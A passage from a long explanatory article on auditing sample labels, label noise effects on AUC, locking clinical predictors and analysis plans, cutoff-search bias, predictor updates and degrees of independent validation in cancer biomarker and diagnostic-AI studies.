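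Cancer can also make a correct sex label look wrong, because some tumours change their XIST activity and male cells grown in the laboratory often lose the Y chromosome. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (Flynn, Chang and Altman, 2021) found that 38% of samples from male donors' cell lines looked female.

The sex check also misses any swap between two people of the same sex. It can catch about half of random swaps in a cohort with equal numbers of men and women, but only 18% if 90% of the cohort are women. It catches almost none in a breast, ovarian or prostate cancer cohort, so these studies need the DNA comparison most.

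The third check looks for duplicates. Lohr, Hellwig and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of sample annotation errors in gene expression datasets*, took the 1,000 most variable gene readings in each cohort and correlated every pair of samples, as Baggerly and Coombes had done with the leukaemia data. They set the cutoff for a duplicate at the widest gap between the correlations and found 32 duplicates in 15 of 45 cohorts.

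In the researchers' own lung cancer cohort, one patient recorded as male had female gene activity. They tested his stored tissue and found male DNA, so the biobank had kept the right specimen. A new array from that tissue correlated at only 0.46 with the old one. The old array correlated at 0.99 with that of a woman in the same cohort. The laboratory had apparently measured her RNA twice and filed the second result under the man's name.

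Duplicates do most damage when one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, because the predictor is then tested on a case it was trained on. Removing repeats within each file misses these. Waldron, Riester and colleagues (2016), in *The Doppelganger Effect*, compared thousands of ovarian, breast, bladder and colorectal cancer profiles across public databases. They found probable duplicates in more than half of the studies, some from different continents, published years apart or measured with different technologies. Names and patient numbers can't be used to find duplicate scans after different organisations have removed identifying details in different ways. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public collection of scans, therefore computes a checksum of the pixels alone and looks for two "patients" with the same image (*Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets*).

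The auditor then checks the feature names by processing the raw machine files again with the manufacturer's list of probes and correlating each row with the row of the same name in the analysis table. If a row matches its neighbour instead, the labels have shifted, as they did at Duke. A quick first test is to check whether the row labelled XIST separates women from men in a mixed cohort. The auditor also confirms that every feature in the signature exists on the version of the assay that the laboratory used. Units and codes in clinical tables need the same care. Writing "resistant" and "sensitive" in full is safer than using 0 and 1.

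Finally, someone who did not prepare the file draws a random sample of patients and compares their treatments and outcomes with pharmacy records, scan reports and pathology reports. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Much smaller samples can uncover gross problems. In the Duke manuscript, which had 24 altered responses among 133 patients, a random sample of 15 records would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. Any error should lead to a check of all the records.

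*Molecular states during acute COVID-19 reveal distinct etiologies of long-term sequelae* combined several checks for mislabelled samples. The researchers compared recorded sex with gene activity, matched RNA to DNA through SNPs and used protein measurements to settle doubtful cases. For example, an antibody level far below those before and after it suggested a swapped tube. They worked out most of the correct labels and excluded the remaining mislabelled samples from every analysis. In a predictor study, whoever corrects the labels should not know the patients' scores, because they may otherwise more readily "correct" the cases that count against the predictor.

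### How often labels are wrong

The largest surveys checked public datasets after publication, mostly with sex-linked genes:

| Survey | What it checked | Samples with an apparent error | Datasets with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toker and colleagues | 70 human gene-activity datasets, 4,160 samples | 2.0% | 46% |
| Lohr and colleagues | 45 cohorts, 38 of them cancer, 4,913 patients | 1.1% | 40% |
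| Flynn and colleagues | Human studies with both sexes | 3.1% | 52% |
| Hu and colleagues | 25,015 clinical DNA samples | 0.44% | Does not apply |

In the survey by Toker and colleagues, eight of the 15 cancer datasets contained at least one mismatched sample, compared with 24 of the 55 others. About 2% of samples were mismatched in both groups, so the cancer datasets may have been more likely to contain a mismatch only because they were larger. In *Detecting sample swaps in diverse NGS data types using linkage disequilibrium*, Javed, Farjoun and colleagues (2020) used DNA comparison to check 8,851 datasets from ENCODE, a large public project on how genes work, and found a similar rate of wrong or ambiguous labels, about 1%.

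Some projects have much higher rates of mislabelling. *SMAP is a pipeline for sample matching in proteogenomics* reports corrections to 54 samples, or 19%, in a large study of brain proteins. *RNA2HLA* reports samples assigned to the wrong person in two of four published datasets. Two of the misassigned samples were used to develop a diagnostic gene signature for an infection.

The true error rates in cohorts with both sexes could be about twice those in the table, because the sex check misses about half of random swaps. But some of the apparent errors may have biological causes. The surveys also cover only samples with a recorded sex, because the check requires one. Flynn and colleagues found that 71% of the human microarray samples in their collection had no recorded sex, although reporting guidelines for such data have existed for years.

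Toker and colleagues also looked into where the errors arise. Twelve publications gave enough detail to compare individual patients, and all 12 already contained the wrong labels, so the mistakes did not come from uploading the data. In four other datasets, laboratories had studied brain tissue from the same collection of donors. One laboratory's data had one mismatch and another's had five, but these involved different donors, whose sex was labelled correctly in the other datasets. The donor records were therefore correct, and someone had probably mixed up the samples. Hu and colleagues traced most of the errors they found to the collection sites, so an audit that starts when samples reach the sequencing laboratory would miss many of them.

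A few errors can change which genes look important. Lohr and colleagues removed the mislabelled and duplicated samples from six lung cancer cohorts and repeated the search for genes associated with survival. Between 12% and 53% of the original genes lost statistical significance. In the worst-affected cohort, eight of the 82 patients had mislabelled or duplicated samples. The comparison overstates the effect of the errors, because removing correctly labelled patients from a small cohort also changes the gene list. Removing the same number of patients at random would show how much of the change was due to the errors.

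In 2018 the FDA and the NCI invited teams to compete at finding samples that had been switched, deliberately or accidentally. *Right data for right patient* (Boja, Težak and colleagues, 2018) introduced the project. The best teams then combined their methods in a free program. Its poster, *COSMO*, describes label checking as a critical step before analysis and public sharing.

### Labels that people make

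DNA testing can confirm whose tumour is on a slide, but the pathologist may still have misread it. Many predictors learn from human judgements or aim to replace them. Doctors use the protein PD-L1 to choose patients for some immunotherapies. In lung cancer, the result is often the percentage of tumour cells that stain for it, with cutoffs at 1% and 50%. Two readers who score the same slide at 45% and 55% nearly agree but may recommend different treatments. For HER2, a growth-related protein, pathologists grade breast tumours 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ by the strength and completeness of the staining around the cells. Faint staining can separate a score of 0 from 1+, a distinction that became more important when drugs for tumours with low HER2 levels became available.

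Aldea and colleagues put software that scores these proteins in class A, their category for tools that automate an established measurement. They ask for a concordance study, which compares the software's results with an accepted reading. If that reading comes from one pathologist, the study measures agreement with that person, including any mistakes they made. At least two people should therefore read each slide, without seeing each other's result, the software's score or the patient's outcome.

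The disagreement between two readers gives a rough estimate of the labelling error. Suppose each reader calls half of 100 slides positive and they agree on 80. They would agree on 50 by chance, so they have achieved 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. According to *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019), researchers generally take values below 0.65 as a sign of high variability. If readers make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong on about 11% of slides, and asking a third reader to decide the 20 disputed slides would cut the error in the final labels to about 3.5%.

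This estimate fails if the readers consistently make the same mistake. McHugh and colleagues call this kind of error reference bias. In one of their examples, a doctor sees a colleague's diagnosis before giving a second opinion. Agreement between the two opinions is then only weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

Experts often disagree about difficult diagnoses. In a sepsis study that McHugh and colleagues analysed, three outside experts reviewed the records of 447 patients. All three agreed with the treating hospital's diagnosis for only 290 patients (65%). For 37 patients, they could not reach a majority diagnosis.

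Relapse and response to treatment also need judgement. Under the usual rules for solid tumours, a partial response means the summed diameters of the tumours chosen for measurement have shrunk by at least 30%. If the total starts at 100 mm, two readers who measure 70 mm and 72 mm on the same scan will record different outcomes. When a patient treated for breast cancer develops a new spot in the lung, doctors must decide whether it is breast cancer that has spread, a separate lung cancer or a scar. The recorded date of relapse depends on when someone ordered the scan, and a patient with no recorded relapse may have stopped attending appointments.

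When outcomes need adjudication, the panel should write down its definitions first, then review the original scans and reports without knowing the treatment or the score. It should record each reader's first opinion as well as the final decision. A 2026 review, *TRIAGE*, asks developers to document how experts produced the labels and to test whether the results hold under other reasonable definitions. It also warns that label errors can differ between patient groups. If doctors investigate one group less often, its members will have fewer recorded relapses, and an accurate predictor may appear to raise false alarms among them.

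### How wrong labels change the measured AUC

Let *a* be the share of patients labelled positive who are really negative, and *b* the share labelled negative who are really positive. "Positive" could mean that the patient relapsed. The AUC compares a random labelled positive with a random labelled negative, which gives four cases:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The positive patient has the higher score with a probability equal to the true AUC.
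- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The probability is then 1 minus the true AUC.
- Both patients are really positive, with probability (1 − a)b. The score is right half the time.
- Both patients are really negative, with probability a(1 − b). Again the score is right half the time.

Adding the four gives:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), and Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama later derived it as a special case of a more general result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). The relation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the score, so that the mislabelled patients are a random draw from their true group.

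| Wrong labels in each group | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.80 | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% (labels reversed) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Random labelling errors therefore pull a good predictor's AUC towards 0.5 and can hide its value. A useless predictor stays at 0.5, apart from chance variation. In a simulation of 200 patients by McHugh and colleagues, mislabelling 5% at random lowered the AUC from 0.977 to 0.940. The formula gives 0.93, well within the simulation's margin of error. Reversing all the labels turns an AUC of 0.80 into 0.20, so a result far below 0.5 should prompt a check of how the labels were coded.

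The values *a* and *b* are shares of the labelled groups, and for rare outcomes they can be very different from the overall error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients relapse and clerks record 5% of all outcomes wrongly. The file then lists 5 relapsed patients as "well" and 45 healthy patients as "relapsed", so 45 of its 140 recorded relapses (32%) are false. A predictor with a true AUC of 0.80 scores only 0.70 on this file, although 95% of the labels are correct. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the recorded relapses. The errors also distort calibration, because the file shows a 14% relapse rate when the true rate is 10%.

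Menon and colleagues showed that when training labels contain random errors, the ranking with the highest AUC on those labels also has the highest AUC on the true ones, although finding it takes more patients as the errors increase. Charoenphakdee and colleagues added that this may not hold for the approximate measures of error that training programs usually minimise, including the one used in ordinary logistic regression.

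Labelling errors linked to the score can make a useless predictor look informative. Suppose 50 of 100 patients with high scores and 50 of 100 with low scores relapse, so the score's AUC is 0.50. A reviewer who can see the scores has to settle some doubtful scans, and wrongly marks ten high scorers as relapsed and ten low scorers as relapse-free. The file still shows 100 relapses, but 60 of them are now among the high scorers, and the AUC is 0.60. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, the same share that lowered a good predictor's AUC to 0.74.

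If developers train software on one pathologist's readings and then test it against the same pathologist's readings, the test counts any mistakes the software copied as correct, even if nobody has cheated. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes more generally that errors in the reference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to be wrong about the same patients. For comparisons between two tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the differences in sensitivity and specificity only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

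Using the formula in reverse, for example to correct a measured AUC of 0.74 with 10% label errors to 0.80, is legitimate only if someone has measured the error rates and shown that the errors are independent of the score. Two of the three people who wrote the McHugh paper worked for a diagnostics company, which has an interest in blaming the comparator for a disappointing result. Their arithmetic is sound, but improving the labels is more convincing than correcting the AUC.

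### Costs, objections and current standards

Toker and colleagues acknowledge that a single swapped sample is unlikely to change the conclusions of a large study. According to the formula, 2% wrong labels in each group would lower an AUC of 0.80 only to 0.79. But an audit also checks for reversed groups, shifted rows, duplicates across training and test sets, and errors that correlate with the score, any of which can produce a false result. In routine care, a swap can also give two patients each other's result, however accurate the predictor is on average.

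Privacy is a harder problem, because data that can link a sample to a patient can also identify that patient. Removing the DNA data does not fully solve this, since the protein study matched profiles to people's genomes about 99.8% of the time. The hospital can run the comparison itself, release only the result ("match" or "no match"), and give approved researchers access to the raw data. Hu and colleagues placed their data in a controlled-access database.

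Older studies may lack source records. *The use of haplotype-specific transcripts improves sample annotation consistency* checked 188 public samples and flagged six as suspicious. Public information was not enough to resolve five of them. Researchers can report results both with and without such samples. If a team cannot trace most of its outcomes to any source, it can still use the data to look for ideas, but it should not use them as the validation that justifies testing a predictor in a trial.

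Checking sex-linked genes and looking for duplicates takes only an analyst's time. DNA matching needs a laboratory test, although in the project that Hu and colleagues describe, the chip for the 96-SNP panel cost about 15% as much as a larger genotyping array and took one day instead of three. Tracing outcomes costs the most. At 20 minutes a record, 150 patients would take 50 hours of skilled work, and second readers or a panel would add more. It is reasonable for the company or trial sponsor that wants to use the predictor on patients to pay, and for public funders to include the cost in grants.

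Standards from 2025 and 2026 cover label quality more clearly than sample identity. The 37 experts behind the recommendations of Aldea and colleagues rated ground truth, the reference against which a tool is judged, as essential, alongside performance and generalisability. They voted on seven aspects of a tool, including cost, speed and fairness, but did not vote on sample identity separately. STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic AI, requires a transparent account of the reference standard, according to *TRIAGE*. Baggerly's 2025 summary of what the US National Institutes of Health asks of grant applicants includes verifying the identity of cell lines, discussing the experimental design and providing a data-sharing plan.

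## Locking the predictor and the analysis plan

Even a predictor built on carefully audited data can change between the study that supports it and its use in the clinic. A new scanner, an updated software library or a different cutoff can alter patients' results, and the published accuracy then describes a version that is no longer in use. Researchers prevent this by locking the predictor, which means fixing and recording every step before validation starts. They also need an analysis plan that states how they will judge the results, because choices made after seeing the outcomes can make a useless score look good.

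### What a lock contains

The Institute of Medicine asked developers to write down every data-processing step, the normalisation method, all weights and other parameters, and the formula that produces the result. The Duke group had published little more than a list of genes, which is not enough. The Institute thought the group had probably never fully locked its procedures, even for the clinical trials.

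The lock also has to cover the laboratory work and the report that the doctor receives, as McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013) explain in *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*. In practice, a team needs to fix at least the following:

| Component | What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Type of tissue, preservation, minimum amount, share of tumour cells | Poor tissue shifts the measurements |
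| Assay | Instrument, reagents, written procedure, control samples | Two laboratories score the same tumour differently |
| Failed samples | Quality limits, when to repeat a test, which result to keep | Staff can drop or repeat results they dislike |
| Normalisation | Method and stored reference values | A score depends on which other patients the laboratory tested that day |
| Features and weights | Exact list, every weight, what to do with missing values | Two people calculate different scores from the same data |
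| Cutoffs | Value, treatment of ties, wording of the report | The same score leads to different advice |
| Software | Version of the code and its libraries, type of computer, random seed | An update changes scores without anyone noticing |

The rule for excluding failed samples is easy to overlook. Suppose a useless predictor is right about 50 of 100 patients. If the team sees the outcomes and then excludes ten of the wrongly predicted samples as poor quality, the accuracy rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%. A quality limit set beforehand would remove correct and wrong predictions alike.

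Some methods make random choices, such as which patients to use for each of several hundred decision trees. A program generates these choices from a number called the random seed, so the same seed gives the same result every time. The Institute of Medicine counted the Duke group's failure to fix the seed as a significant error. But a fixed seed can hide unstable predictions. If a tumour's predicted probability of response is 35% with one seed and 65% with another, fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable but still arbitrary. Developers should therefore run the program with many seeds and report how much the predictions vary. McShane and colleagues consider a model unsuitable for clinical predictions if this variation remains large.

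### Normalising one patient at a time

Normalisation removes technical differences between samples, such as one scan being brighter than another. Many methods do this by comparing all the samples in a batch, which works in a research study but not in a clinic where patients arrive one by one.

The simplest normalisation method subtracts the gene's batch average from each reading. Suppose a patient's reading for a gene is 8. In a batch with an average of 6 the normalised value is +2, and in a batch with an average of 9 it is −1. The same gene in the same tumour therefore counts as unusually active in one batch and unusually inactive in the other. If the laboratory tests the patient alone, the average for each gene is the patient's own reading, so every normalised value is 0 and every patient tested alone gets the same score.

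More elaborate methods have the same weakness. Robust Multi-array Average, a standard method for microarrays, uses all the arrays to estimate how strongly each probe responds, so adding arrays can change the values for the existing ones. The Duke software had a related fault, because it calculated its metagene weights from the training and test samples together.

A patient's classification can change as a result. *Breast cancer clustering integrating complete gene expression profiles and genetic ancestry* (2026) compared two ways of preparing data on 204 breast tumours from 12 projects. One corrected for differences between projects across all 204 samples, and the other used uncorrected data from each project separately. The standard software assigned 24 tumours (12%) to different subtypes depending on the method. Many tumours were hard to classify anyway, and 73 had no subtype with a probability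 of 0.6 or more.

One solution is to store the reference values when locking the predictor and use them for every later patient. *A Predictor of Pathological Complete Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy* (2019) normalised samples from 304 validation patients with values from the 519 patients in the development data and left out batch correction, to imitate testing one patient at a time. Breast cancer subtypes needed a similar solution because researchers had discovered them by grouping similar tumours, so classifying one new tumour meant analysing all the others again. *The molecular portraits of breast tumors are conserved across microarray platforms* (2006) replaced the grouping with five stored average profiles and assigned each new tumour to the one it resembled most. The 21-gene test avoids the problem because it measures its reference genes in the same sample as its other genes.

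Processing samples one at a time may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Microarray Normalization Revisited for Reproducible Breast Cancer Biomarkers* (2020) predicted receptor status, such as whether a tumour responds to oestrogen, from two genes per receptor. Its predictors misclassified 9.7% of patients when all arrays were normalised together and 10.7% when each was normalised separately. Adding batch correction to the separately normalised arrays raised the error to 15–27%. Predictors that use many genes may behave differently.

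Stored reference values cannot correct for a machine that slowly drifts. The laboratory needs to run the same control samples regularly to detect drift, and reject batches in which the controls fall outside preset limits.

### The three stages and the bright line

The Institute of Medicine described test development as three successive stages.

1. **Discovery.** Researchers check the quality of the data without knowing the outcomes, build the model and lock the computing steps. They decide what result would count as success, and only then try the model on independent samples. The Institute strongly discouraged changes after this point unless the team has yet another independent set.
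2. **Test validation.** A laboratory certified to test patients turns the research method into a routine test and checks its analytical and clinical performance. It may replace the research instruments with its own, but it may not change the computing steps. At the end, the team locks the whole test, including the assay.
3. **Evaluation of clinical utility and use.** Researchers examine whether the test helps patients. McShane and colleagues list the options as testing stored samples from a finished study, running a trial in which the result does not affect care, or running one in which it does.

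The "bright line" falls between the second and third stages. A team that changes the test after crossing it must return to test validation, get ethics board approval again and possibly consult the FDA. The rule is strict because a change at that point can affect how people in a trial are treated.

The clinical laboratory changes the instruments after the formula is locked, so the scores may shift, as they did when researchers used the 21-gene formula with another kit. A cutoff chosen on the research instrument could then put patients in the wrong group. McShane and colleagues therefore require evidence that the modified test gives results highly comparable to those of the version that passed clinical validation.

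### The National Cancer Institute's checklist

While the Institute of Medicine was working on its report, the NCI held a workshop and then set up a group to turn the principles into a practical checklist. The result, published in October 2013, has 30 items: four on specimens, six on the assay, nine on the model, six on trial design, and five on ethics, law and regulation. Seven of them deal directly with locking or with keeping the analysis blind:

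| Item | What the team must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Review how the assay changed during development and establish when the developers locked the whole test | Laboratories change methods as costs, reagents and machines change, so older results may not be comparable |
| 7 | Set quality limits for batches and individual samples | Technical faults can spoil one result or a whole batch |
| 14 | Confirm that all processing steps and cutoffs match the version behind the performance claims | Even a small adjustment can alter performance |
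| 15 | Show that the program can score one patient at a time, and estimate how much its results vary | Trial patients join over time, and unstable scores predict outcomes less well |
| 18 | Check that the validation was blind, with signed and dated proof that the lock came before the release of any validation data | A predictor that influences care needs unequivocal evidence |
| 23 | Describe the complete test and the analysis plan in the trial protocol | A test needs the same rigour as a new drug |
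| 24 | Put the study statistician in control of the links between outcomes, measurements and scores | Staff who can see the links can no longer judge blindly |

Item 19 tells teams to search for published letters, retractions and other unanswered questions about the predictor. For the Duke trials, such a search would have turned up the 2007 letter in *Nature Medicine*.

*OMICS-based personalized oncology*, a 2013 commentary, noted that many of the checklist's criteria were not new and considered them most relevant to teams that had chosen to cross the bright line. The checklist has no pass mark, and McShane and colleagues accepted that early studies could not meet every item. The NCI planned to use it when reviewing trials it supports. Other sponsors could adopt the checklist, but it did not require them to.

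### What an unlocked cutoff costs

Cutoffs need particular care because trying many of them is easy, and published papers often don't report it. A researcher might divide patients at every possible value of a marker, compare survival in the two groups each time and report the cutoff with the smallest p-value. If the marker is useless, a single cutoff fixed in advance should give a p-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time, but the best of many cutoffs will do so more often.

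In *Why do so many prognostic factors fail to pan out?*, Hilsenbeck, Clark and McGuire (1992) simulated breast cancer patients with a marker unrelated to relapse. In each of several hundred simulated studies, they used half the patients to find the best cutoff. About 25% of the studies produced a false-positive result with ten possible cutoffs, and about 38% did with 50. The rate approached 50% as the number of cutoffs neared the number of patients. When they tested the chosen cutoff once on the other half, the false-positive rate was 5%, however many cutoffs they had tried.

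Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, put the false-positive rate of this method at around 40%, citing work he published with colleagues in 1994. The figure is sound for a marker with many possible values but too high for one with only a few. If the tests were independent, ten would give at least one false positive 40% of the time, and 50 would do so 92% of the time. The real figures are lower because neighbouring cutoffs divide the patients in almost the same way.

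Searching for a cutoff also exaggerates the effect of markers that have some value. In another of Hilsenbeck and colleagues' simulations, the marker separated patients with a 70% chance of staying relapse-free for five years from patients with a 76% chance. A search over 50 cutoffs found a significant difference 60% of the time, but the independent test confirmed it less than 20% of the time. A later study may therefore fail to repeat a finding even when the marker has a small effect and both teams worked honestly.

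Altman looked through a few then-recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer* and found three studies that had apparently searched for the best cutoff. In one of them, a p-value of 0.0224 became 0.29 after correction for the search, and another of 0.0028 became 0.06. The problem still occurs. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) deliberately searched for the best cutoff of a gene's activity in three groups of patients with brain tumours. In one group, correction raised the p-value from 0.0041 to 0.094. In another, the best cutoff made high activity look protective, the opposite of the result in the first.

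A team can correct the p-value for the number of cutoffs tested. For a marker with seven possible cutoffs, Hilsenbeck and colleagues calculated that each test should use a significance threshold of about 1.2% to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This correction protects against a false claim, but the cutoff is still fitted to the patients used to choose it. Analysing the score as a continuous number avoids searching for a cutoff, although doctors still need one for a yes-or-no decision. The most reliable method is to choose the cutoff on one group of patients, fix it and test it once on another. Artera's developers set their cutoff using 4,332 patients before the validation study.

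*Methodological Insights on Biomarker‐Based Patient Selection* (2025) reviewed advice that the European Medicines Agency gave companies planning studies. Cutoffs came up in 11 cases, and the agency's main complaints were that companies gave little information on how they had chosen a cutoff or had no plan for finding a suitable one.

### Writing the analysis plan

The cutoff is only one of many choices. A team with two possible endpoints, three ways of handling failed samples and two definitions of the patient group can run 12 different analyses. An analysis plan picks one as the main analysis before anyone sees the outcomes. An invented plan for validating a relapse score might contain these entries:

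| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Women with high scores have more distant relapses than women with low scores |
| Predictor | Version 1.0, with the code, weights and cutoff in a file whose SHA-256 checksum begins 4b1e90 |
| Patients | All women with hormone-sensitive cancer and no affected lymph nodes who had surgery at Hospitals C and D from 2008 to 2014 and have stored tissue |
| Exclusions | Less than 20% tumour cells, or two failed quality checks; the paper will give the number for each reason |
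| Main endpoint | Time to distant relapse, judged by two reviewers who do not know the score |
| Main analysis | Log-rank test comparing scores above 25 with scores of 25 or below |
| Success | P below 0.05, with more relapses in the high-score group |
| Size | 66 relapses, or about 660 patients if 10% relapse |
| Other analyses | Calibration, AUC and added value over tumour size and grade, all labelled as secondary |
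| Timing | One analysis, after the 66th relapse |
| Responsible people | Named laboratory head, programmer and statistician |

The number of relapses comes from a standard formula for two groups of equal size:

relapses needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio that the team wants to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 requires 66 relapses, and detecting a ratio of 1.5 requires 191. Without this calculation, a team could stop as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, which raises the false-positive rate for the same reason that searching for a cutoff does.

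A statistically significant result may still be too weak to guide treatment, so the plan should also specify how low the relapse rate in the low-score group must be before doctors could reasonably withhold chemotherapy.

Plans sometimes have to change, for example because tissue turns out to be too old or a hospital withdraws. The team can amend the plan openly while the outcomes remain hidden, giving the date and reason for each change. Once the outcomes are revealed, the team can report any new analysis as exploratory, alongside the planned one.

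### Proving that the plan came first

A plan in a researcher's own files is weak evidence of what was planned and when, because the researcher can change the document or its date. A public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, records when someone submitted a plan and keeps earlier versions. Studies on stored samples can use a registry too, but they do so less often than drug trials.

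A company that does not want to publish its formula can instead register a checksum of the file that contains it. The checksum carries no date, so a third party has to record when it received the checksum. The checksum also does not show that only one file existed. A team could register the checksums of ten versions and later reveal the one that worked, so the registry entry should include the number of versions the team will test.

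Neither method shows whether the developers already had the outcomes, as the Duke group did for its supposedly blind predictions. McShane and colleagues recommend that an "honest broker", a third party outside the development team, hold the outcomes. The work can then proceed in this order:

1. The developers lock the software, sign and date the plan, and register the checksums.
2. The laboratory measures the validation samples under code numbers, without any information on outcomes.
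3. The locked program calculates the scores, and the laboratory sends them to the broker.
4. The broker links scores to outcomes and runs the planned analysis once.

This arrangement can't work for a public data set whose outcomes anyone can download. Registration still helps, because the team has to name the patients it will use, which the Duke paper on cisplatin did not do. But readers have to trust that the team had not already tried the predictor on those patients.

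### Should a predictor be allowed to improve?

The need to update a predictor is a good reason to replace old versions, but a weak reason to let it change continuously. People often object to locking because software based on machine learning should get better as it sees more patients. A locked predictor can also become outdated. If a new drug halves the relapse rate, a score developed before the drug arrived will overstate patients' risk, and continuing to use it unchanged would harm them.

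If a predictor changes continuously, two patients with identical tumours could receive different advice a week apart, with no validation study behind either result. Learning from routine care can also go wrong when the score affects treatment. Suppose that 30% of patients with a type of tumour relapse without chemotherapy and 15% relapse with it, and that doctors follow the score and treat all of them. The relapse rate in the new records is then 15%, so a program retrained on them may classify these tumours as low risk. The next patients then go without chemotherapy, and 30% of them relapse. Developers can adjust for treatment, but they need reliable treatment records and some comparable patients who were not treated. For breast cancer, the ten-year outcomes also arrive too late for quick learning.

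The alternative is a series of locked versions. In the United States, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. ArteraAI Breast has a narrow plan, which lets the company add scanners and file formats while the algorithm stays locked.

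Even a change this limited can affect patients. In the repeat-scanning study that the FDA summarised, the network placed three of the 50 specimens mostly in one risk group with one scanner model and mostly in the other group with the second model. The study deliberately included several specimens near the cutoff, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower than 6%. The network was the same for both scanner models. Its validation still supports the risk groups on average, but it does not support the classification of each of these patients. A plan for adding scanners should therefore limit how many patients may change group, as well as how much the average score may move.

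Retraining the network would be a much larger change, because the new weights can alter anyone's score. A plan could allow it if each new version reaches a set performance on a test set, but reusing the same test set brings back the problem of the searched cutoff. If 20 retrained versions each had a true AUC of 0.70 and independent chance errors of about 0.03, the best would appear to have an AUC of about 0.76. In practice the apparent gain would be smaller, since all versions are tested on the same patients, but the company would still release a version that only looked better. Each release therefore needs new test patients, or a broker who allows one test per version.

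ESMO's requirements can guide how much evidence a new version needs. Besides the concordance studies for automated measurements, Aldea and colleagues ask for data on patient outcomes when software makes a new kind of prediction. They also want evidence for every setting in which doctors will use the tool, covering differences in how laboratories acquire and process the data. The natural first step for an update is to run the old and new versions on the same patients and compare the results.

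Agreement between versions is reassuring if the update was meant to change nothing, such as a faster program or a new file format. It is a poor measure of improvement, because a better version has to disagree with the old one about some patients. An invented comparison of 1,000 patients shows what can go wrong:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 600 | 610 |
| Relapses among them | 18 (3.0%) | 24 (3.9%) |
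| High-risk patients | 400 | 390 |
| Relapses among them | 68 (17.0%) | 62 (15.9%) |

Both versions put 950 patients in the same risk group, and their overall figures look similar. The new version moved 20 patients from low to high risk, none of whom relapsed, and 30 from high to low risk, six of whom relapsed. Doctors using the new version might have advised those 30 patients against chemotherapy, although 20% of them relapsed. The developers should therefore report outcomes separately for the patients whose group changed. Thirty patients are too few for a precise estimate, so a useful comparison may need several thousand.

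Evidence of clinical utility is the hardest to carry over to a new version. If a trial showed that patients do well when doctors follow version 1, it supports version 2 only for patients who get the same advice from both. To avoid repeating the trial, McShane and colleagues suggest a bridging study, which uses stored samples to show that a modified test performs as well as the original. They also recommend asking trial patients to consent to sample storage for this purpose. With digital slides, developers can easily rescore every trial patient and use the trial's outcomes to see how the reclassified patients fared under the treatment they received. But the outcomes of patients whom the old version directed to one treatment don't show how they would have done on the other. If a new version changes the advice for many such patients, it needs a new trial.

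## Testing on independent patients

A locked predictor still has to work on patients whose data were not used to build it. Developers call many kinds of test "independent", from tests on a few patients set aside at random to tests on a cohort from another continent. The more the test patients have in common with the training patients, the more faults the test will miss.

### Degrees of independence

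| Test | Test patients | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The training patients, left out in turn | Overfitting | Quirks of the cohort; choices made after seeing all the data |
| Held-out split | A random share of the cohort, set aside at the start | Overfitting in the finished predictor | Quirks that the whole cohort shares, such as its scanners |
| Later patients, same hospital | People treated after the lock | Changes in drugs, staff and machines | Anything peculiar to that hospital |
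| Other hospitals | People with different doctors, machines and records | Dependence on local equipment and habits | Selective reporting by the developers |
| Outside team that holds the outcomes | Any of the above | Tuning to the outcomes, convenient exclusions | Problems in kinds of patient the cohort lacks |

Resampling is the weakest test because it reuses the training patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes its simplest form, leave-one-out cross-validation. A program sets one patient aside, builds a predictor from scratch on the others and predicts that patient's outcome. It repeats this for every patient and counts the errors. With 100 patients, it builds 100 slightly different predictors, but doctors will use a different one, built on all 100. The error rate therefore describes the method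 of building predictors rather than the final predictor.

A held-out split tests the final predictor on samples that were not used to develop it. Simon cites an international lymphoma study as an example of good practice. Its team tried several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of the samples and agreed on one before looking at the data for the remaining third, and they adjusted nothing afterwards. However, both parts of a random split still share the cohort's peculiarities.

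Testing a predictor on later patients at the same hospital exposes it to new drugs and replacement scanners. These patients' outcomes had not yet happened when the developers locked the predictor, so nobody can have tuned it to them. Testing on patients at other hospitals adds differences in equipment and record-keeping. Aldea and colleagues ask for validation data that are "entirely independent" of the training and tuning data, which they define as no overlap in data sources, patients or collection processes. A random split of one dataset does not meet that definition, because both parts share the same source and collection process.

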